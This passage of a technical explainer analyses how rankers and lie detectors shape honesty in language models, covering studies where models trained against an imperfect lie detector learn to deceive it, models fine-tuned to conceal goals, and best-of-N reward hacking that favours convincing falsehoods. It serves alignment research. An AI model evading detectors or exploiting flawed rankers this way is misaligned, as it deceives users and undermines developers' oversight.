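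The detector's hit rate is the share of lies that it flags. Together with the two probabilities, it gives the share of all comparisons in which the label favours the lie:

| Hit rate | Lie favoured, from the stated rewards | Lie favoured, if the paper's 5% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 73% |
| 50% | 43% | 39% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 18% | 12% |
| 100% | 12% | 5% |

With the stated rewards, the labels usually favour the truth once the hit rate passes about 38%. A ranker that learned only which kind of answer usually wins would then put truthful answers first. But a ranker that learned the labels in full detail would still put undetected lies first at any hit rate below 100%. A ranker that predicts the labels more accurately can therefore choose honest answers less often. Consistent with this, Cundy and Gleave found that a reward model better at predicting the intended rewards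 generally led to more deception at the same hit rate.

They used the labels to train Llama models with either DPO, which learns from the fixed pairs, or a form of reinforcement learning in which the language model writes new answers and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. The reinforcement learning results depended heavily on the detector's hit rate. Models stayed mostly honest when it was high, but when it fell below about 70%, the large majority of their answers were deceptive. DPO was much less sensitive to the hit rate, and deception stayed below 25% at realistic rates. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model also kept models trained with reinforcement learning more honest.

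Cundy and Gleave recommend hit rates above 90%, training on fixed pairs, keeping the trained model very close to a trusted one, and using a separate detector that isn't used for labelling. The exact thresholds may not carry over to other settings, because the experiment used one dataset and a formula in place of human labellers. The formula also assumes that people prefer a lie they haven't noticed, whereas the crowd workers in the sycophancy experiment usually chose the correction even when they couldn't check it.

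### Ranking by correctness and ranking by belief

The labels in both experiments mistakenly reward false answers. Even with perfectly accurate labels, developers would have to choose whether to reward correct answers or answers the model believes, and the two differ whenever the model is sincerely wrong.

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Anthropic researchers Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested models set up to be dishonest in five settings. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, as Ren and colleagues do, and don't require any intent to mislead. In some settings, developers had fine-tuned Claude models to conceal a goal or an instruction. In others, the prompt gave an ordinary Claude model a reason to answer falsely.

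To show that a false answer was a lie, the researchers had to show that the model knew the correct answer. In two of the settings, they asked each question 20 times under conditions where the model normally answers truthfully, and kept only the questions it got right at least 75% of the time. They then measured its accuracy on the same questions under the conditions that led to false answers. If accuracy fell by 20 percentage points or more, for example from 90% to 65%, they counted the model as dishonest on that question.

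This filter removes most questions on which correctness and belief differ. On the remaining questions, a ranker trained on correct answers and one trained on believed answers would be given almost the same labels, so a test on them could not show which the ranker had learned. Researchers would need questions on which the model is consistently wrong, where a ranker of correct answers should rank the true answer higher and a ranker of beliefs should rank the model's mistake higher.

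In the two earlier experiments, too, the model could have recognised most of the false answers as false. In the lie-detector dataset, the truth is in the background information the model has just read. Claude 2 rated most of the misconceptions as almost certainly false, and for those, the correction ranks first and the sycophantic answer fails by both standards. Claude 2 was less sure about the misconceptions at the hardest level, so some of the sycophantic answers there may have matched what it believed, and ranking by belief would not have corrected those.

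Belief is useful as a standard because it can apply where people don't know the right answer. Wang and colleagues therefore allowed no labelled examples from the settings they tested. Asking a model to check its own statements for falsehoods separated lies from honest answers with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning the model on general examples of honesty and adding an honesty prompt raised this to 0.88. Probes trained on general true and false statements did poorly in early tests, and the researchers did not pursue them. The honest head has an easier task because it trains on graded answers to the same kind of questions it later ranks.

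Dishonest models also produced honest answers that a ranker could select. Wang and colleagues estimated how often at least one of k answers was honest, using the same formula that Brown and colleagues use for coverage. In four of the five settings, sampling four answers to a prompt encouraging honesty produced at least one honest answer more often than sampling a single answer from a model fine-tuned for honesty.

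One confession among several denials can be enough for a person auditing a model, because it gives them something specific to investigate. A ranker would have to identify the confession on its own. Using a lie detector's scores as a training reward would be harder still, since the detector would have to stay accurate as the model adapted to it. Wang and colleagues cite the lie-detector experiment on this point but leave the question open.

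## Why more candidates can make a flawed ranker worse

With oracle selection, a larger candidate set can only improve the expected result. With a ranker that makes mistakes, it can also make the result worse. Adding candidates makes the set more likely to include an honest answer, but also more likely to include a falsehood that the ranker overrates. For example, the Claude 2 preference model sometimes scored sycophantic answers above corrections.

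### One rare mistake

Suppose that 30% of a model's answers to a question are honest, 69% are plainly dishonest and 1% are convincing falsehoods. The ranker scores every convincing falsehood above every honest answer, and every honest answer above every plainly dishonest one. Best-of-N selection draws N independent answers and returns the one the ranker scores highest.

The user gets an honest answer if the set contains at least one honest answer and no convincing falsehood. The chance of drawing no convincing falsehood is 0.99^N. This includes the cases where all N answers are plainly dishonest, which have a probability of 0.69^N and leave nothing honest to return. Subtracting them gives

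P(honest answer returned) = 0.99^N − 0.69^N

| Candidates (N) | 1 | 4 | 10 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed ranker | 30% | 73% | 88% | 53% | 8% |
| Oracle selection | 30% | 76% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At first the second term shrinks quickly, because a few more draws almost always produce an honest answer. The chance of choosing an honest answer peaks at ten candidates. After that the first term dominates, and from 120 candidates on, the ranker does worse than picking a single answer at random.

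Given one honest and one dishonest answer drawn at random, this ranker picks the honest one 98.6% of the time, because the dishonest one is plainly dishonest 69 times out of 70. Making convincing falsehoods rarer only delays the point at which adding candidates makes the ranker's choices worse. If they make up 0.1% of answers, the ranker gets 99.9% of pairs right, and its chance of choosing an honest answer peaks at 98% with about 16 candidates but drops to 37% with 1,000.

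Suppose a second ranker recognises only one honest answer in ten, puts those answers at the top and orders the rest at random. It gets only 55% of pairs right, and with ten candidates it returns an honest answer 47% of the time, far less often than the first ranker. With 256 candidates it does so over 99.9% of the time, because it always ranks an honest answer first when it recognises one.

### A case where more candidates always help

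Suppose instead that answers vary continuously in quality, and that quality and score are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let ρ be the correlation between them. Among answers with a score of s, the average quality is then ρs. The chosen answer has the highest of N scores, so

expected gain in quality = ρ · (expected maximum of N standard normal values)

The expected maximum is 1.03 for four values, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. For large N it grows like √(2 ln N), which keeps rising, but more and more slowly. With ρ = 0.5, the gain is 0.77 standard deviations for ten candidates and 1.62 for 1,000. As long as ρ is positive, extra candidates never make the ranker's choices worse on average, even though a ranker with ρ = 0.5 puts the better of two random answers first only two thirds of the time.

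The ranker overrates the answers it chooses. With 1,000 candidates, the chosen answer has an average score of 3.24 but an average quality of 1.62. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. But overrating alone doesn't make the choice worse. Head B in the earlier regression example still chose correctly with all its scores 3 points too high.

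### The upper tails decide

In the normal case, average quality rises with the score at every level, but in the first example it rises only up to the 99th percentile of scores and then drops to zero. With N candidates, the chosen answer's average percentile is N/(N + 1), which is about the 91st for ten candidates and above the 99th for 256. A larger set therefore makes the result depend more on the very highest scores, and a test on random pairs contains few answers with scores that high.

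*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, and the ranker scores a correct answer above a wrong one with probability a. Going from one candidate to two then changes the chance of picking a correct answer by p(1 − p)(2a − 1). The second candidate therefore helps whenever the ranker correctly orders more than half of the pairs that contain one correct and one wrong answer.

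With many candidates, the upper tails of the two groups' scores take over. If both groups have normally distributed scores, the highest score in each grows roughly like

mean + standard deviation × √(2 ln N)

The standard deviation multiplies a growing quantity, so the group with the larger spread eventually wins, even if its mean is lower. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The two highest scores are about equal when

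N* = exp[ (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ]

This number is extremely sensitive to the spread. In the following cases, correct answers have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean one point above that of wrong answers:

| Standard deviation of wrong answers | Pairs ranked correctly | N* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 71% | about 7 |
| 1.3 | 73% | about 260 |
| 1.2 | 74% | about 270,000 |

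The three rankers would perform almost the same in a test on pairs, but one becomes unreliable after a handful of candidates, while another would be safe at any practical number. N* is a rough guide to where the decline begins, not the exact best number of candidates.

Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in real scores. They took 10,000 answers per problem from Brown and colleagues' collection, covering 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model, and scored them with six leading reward models. Correct answers had the higher mean score in about 89% of cases, but wrong answers often had the larger spread of scores, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall as N grows. Accuracy did fall at larger N in several settings.

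Even when an imperfect ranker's failure rate approaches zero as the number of candidates N grows, it falls more slowly than an oracle's, which shrinks exponentially with N. If correct and incorrect answers have the same mean score and the correct answers' scores have 1.5 times the spread, the ranker's failure rate shrinks only about as fast as N^−1.25, so doubling a large candidate set cuts it by a factor of about 2.4.

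### Four ways quality can change with N

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns. The last column gives the conditions under which Yano and colleagues' normal model produces each one:

| Pattern | As N grows, quality | Normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | rises | correct answers have the higher mean and at least as much spread |
| Reward hacking | rises, then falls | correct answers have the higher mean, wrong ones more spread |
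| Reward grokking | falls, then rises | wrong answers have the higher mean, correct ones more spread |
| Immediate decline | falls | wrong answers have the higher mean and at least as much spread |

Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that as selection gets stronger, for example through a larger N, average true quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. The theorem assumes that stronger selection shifts probability smoothly towards higher scores, and that true quality is never negative and has an upper limit. Best-of-N selection meets these conditions once each score is replaced by its percentile.

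The theorem seems to need a further condition. Suppose that in the first example 0.01% of answers are honest and score even higher than the convincing falsehoods, whose share shrinks to 0.99%. The chance of returning an honest answer becomes

(0.99^N − 0.69^N) + (1 − 0.9999^N)

The quality of the chosen answer rises to 88% at ten candidates, falls to about 6% at 500 and climbs back to 63% at 10,000, so it changes direction twice. It can change direction only once if the average quality of answers at each score changes direction at most once as the score rises. A developer who sees quality fall therefore can't be sure that it would keep falling with more candidates.

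### How far selection moves the model

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by its KL divergence from ordinary sampling. They divide each selected answer's probability under selection by its probability under ordinary sampling, take the logarithm, and average over the selected answers. The divergence is zero if selection leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Many papers give this divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N. To derive the formula, suppose that no two samples are ever identical or tied. The percentile u of a single sample then has a uniform density of 1, and the highest of N percentiles has a density of N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first, with u drawn from the second. This equals log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u), and the average of log u is −1/N, which gives the formula.

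*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the divergence formula is only an upper bound. The proof assumes a finite number of possible answers, each with a different score. If no answer has a probability above δ, the bound exceeds the true divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, so it is accurate for long texts that rarely repeat. For short answers it can be far too high. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N grows. On the Volvo B58 question, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, so if a ranker always put "BMW" first, the divergence would approach only 0.27.

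The divergence measures how much selection changes the answers, not whether it improves them. Its bound is 1.4 for ten candidates and 4.5 for 256, whether the ranker is perfect or flawed. Beirami and colleagues also show that, with N candidates, the chosen answer outscores a fresh sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time. Between ten and 256 candidates, that limit rises from 91% to 99.6%, while the share of the flawed ranker's choices that are honest falls from 88% to 8%. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a small shift can do a lot of harm if the answers the ranker overrates are already fairly common, and that a large shift can be harmless if the ranker stays accurate.

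### A small average error can cause a large loss

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, relate the loss from selection to the ranker's average error. They compare best-of-N selection with a better strategy for answering, for example one that always gives an honest answer. Leaving out constant factors, they prove that the loss in quality is at most

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

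R is the largest possible score, and ε² is the mean squared difference between score and true quality over the model's ordinary answers. C measures how much more often the better strategy gives its answers than the model does. In the first example, always answering honestly makes each honest answer 1/0.30, or about 3.3, times as likely, so C is about 3.3. Huang and colleagues call C coverage, but a lower value is better here, whereas a higher value is better when coverage means a share of questions. The bound holds once N is large enough relative to C.

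As N grows, the first term falls because a larger set is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second rises because the set is also more likely to contain an answer that the ranker overrates. Suppose the ranker in the first example scores plainly dishonest answers 0, honest answers 1 and convincing falsehoods 2, while true quality is 1 for honest answers and 0 for all others. The ranker misjudges only the falsehoods, so ε² is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. Although this average error is small, the second term reaches 1, the largest possible loss, at just 25 candidates.

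Huang and colleagues construct problems where the loss does grow about as fast as the second term, so this growth is not only a weakness of the proof. They also show that even with the best N, the loss can remain near ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method reduces it to about ε. If ε is 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, again ignoring constants.

Best-of-N selection can match the best possible method, up to a logarithmic factor, if the better strategy doesn't make any single answer far more likely than the model does. The right number of candidates is then about C · log(R/ε). For the first example this gives 7.7, close to the exact optimum of ten, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor.

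### Limiting the number of candidates

The simplest remedy is to stop adding candidates before quality falls. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, a procedure that uses a set of answers with both the ranker's scores and true quality grades. It estimates average quality at each score percentile and solves for the N at which quality stops rising, which would be ten in the first example.

One test of tuned selection used 60,000 answers to a single request for a summary, with scores deliberately made misleading at the top. Even when only the top 5% of scores were misleading, tuned selection gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-N selection once there were roughly 50 or more candidates. In a second test, small rankers learned from the choices of a larger reward model, which stood in for true quality. When adding candidates eventually lowered quality, tuning brought it back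 to its peak. When the small ranker disagreed with the larger model from the start, the best setting was not to select at all.

No single limit on the number of candidates suits every question. Suppose 3% of the answers to a harder question are honest and, as before, 1% are convincing falsehoods. The best number of candidates is about 45, which gives an honest answer 48% of the time, compared with 24% for ten candidates. Using 45 on the easier question would lower the chance of an honest answer from 88% to 64%.

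Yano and colleagues therefore estimate a limit for each question without labels. They fit two normal distributions to the scores seen so far and assume that the one with the higher mean represents correct answers. Sampling stops once the number of candidates passes the estimated N*, provided that the lower-mean distribution has the larger spread and at least 32 candidates have been drawn. With the reward model that showed the most declines, this method was more accurate than ordinary best-of-N selection on the problems where accuracy fell, and it needed far fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy on the other problems.

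The rule would probably fail on the first example. By the 32nd candidate, the system would be well past the optimum, and 72% of the time it would not have drawn a single convincing falsehood. If it had drawn any, the fit could misclassify them as correct answers because of their high scores. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that score distributions far from normal need more study.

The honest head may avoid the problem simply by choosing from a small set. Xie and colleagues' diagram shows four candidates, and the flawed ranker in the first example still benefits when candidates are added beyond four.

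### Softer selection

Another remedy keeps a large candidate set but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring candidate. Soft best-of-N selection, which Khalaf and colleagues also tune, picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), so 1/λ acts like the temperature in sampling.

Huang and colleagues instead make the probability of choosing a candidate proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and they never choose candidates below the threshold. The threshold depends on a setting that controls how cautious the selection is. This rule limits the χ² divergence, which penalises large increases in any answer's probability more heavily than the KL divergence does. For a fixed setting, they prove a limit on the loss that holds however large N becomes.

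With the scores of 0, 1 and 2 and a very large candidate set, soft selection returns an honest answer at most 64% of the time, because the exponential gives a convincing falsehood several times the weight of an honest answer. With a threshold of 0, Huang and colleagues' rule gives the falsehood only twice the weight, so it returns an honest answer 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), or 94%, of the time. But a threshold above 1 would leave only falsehoods, so this rule also has to be tuned.

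In one paper's tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N selection rose and then fell as the number of sampled answers, N, grew, while the accuracy of the paper's own method stayed close to its highest level.

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that subtract a penalty from each score. One penalty is larger for answers to which the model assigns low probability, which resembles the honest head's use of the model's likelihood. Another is the candidate's average distance in meaning from the rest of the set, so it favours answers that resemble the others, much as majority voting does. A third uses sentence length and did at least as well as the others in the experiments on general preferences.

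A KL penalty can be understood as protection against the worst case. When the method picks an answer at random according to adjusted probabilities, the penalty is equivalent to assuming that the ranker may have overrated each answer and choosing the strategy with the best guaranteed result. The assumption is that an answer with probability π is overrated by at most β · log(1/π), where β is the strength of the penalty. This allows for an error of up to 5.3β in the score of an answer with a probability of 0.5%, but only 0.7β for one with a probability of 50%. The guarantee doesn't cover the simpler version that always returns the answer with the best adjusted score.

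### Lower scores for unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, including good ones. They try to detect the answers on which the ranker itself is unreliable. A second network learns to predict the ranker's hidden state for typical answers from the language model. On an unfamiliar answer its prediction tends to be poor, and the method subtracts this error from the score:

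adjusted score = score − λ × prediction error

The researchers trained the second network only on GSM8K and used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write the answers. They also tested the method on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell shows accuracy at the best N, then at 512 candidates:

| Accuracy (%), best N / N = 512 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
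|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Ranker with penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

At 512 candidates, the penalty added 9.6 points to the ranker's accuracy on GSM8K. The paper's advertised gain of 15.5% compares the ranker with the penalty, at its best number of candidates (N), to the ranker alone at 512. Using the best N for the ranker alone would have recovered about four fifths of the 9.6 points. On the other two sets, the ranker alone at its best N did better than the ranker with the penalty at 512. However, a developer would need labelled answers to find that N, and the penalty reduces the accuracy lost by choosing N poorly.

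On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the penalty alone did best, so adding the ranker's score made the choices worse. The penalty may partly reward the right format. In one of the paper's examples, the ranker put a long, wrong answer that also ignored the formatting instruction first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The results of Kirin's selector, which used only length and format, show how much such clues can help.

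Most of these tests use mathematics, programming or general preferences, where a high-scoring error may look unusual, but a false statement of fact can be the most familiar answer. "BMW" was Gemma's usual answer to the B58 question, so a penalty for unfamiliar answers would probably not affect it and could lower the score of "Volvo", which is correct but rare. The penalty could also lower the score of "I am not sure" if the typical answers used for training seldom include an abstention. Adding abstentions to that training data might solve this second problem, but it would not help the penalty catch familiar falsehoods.
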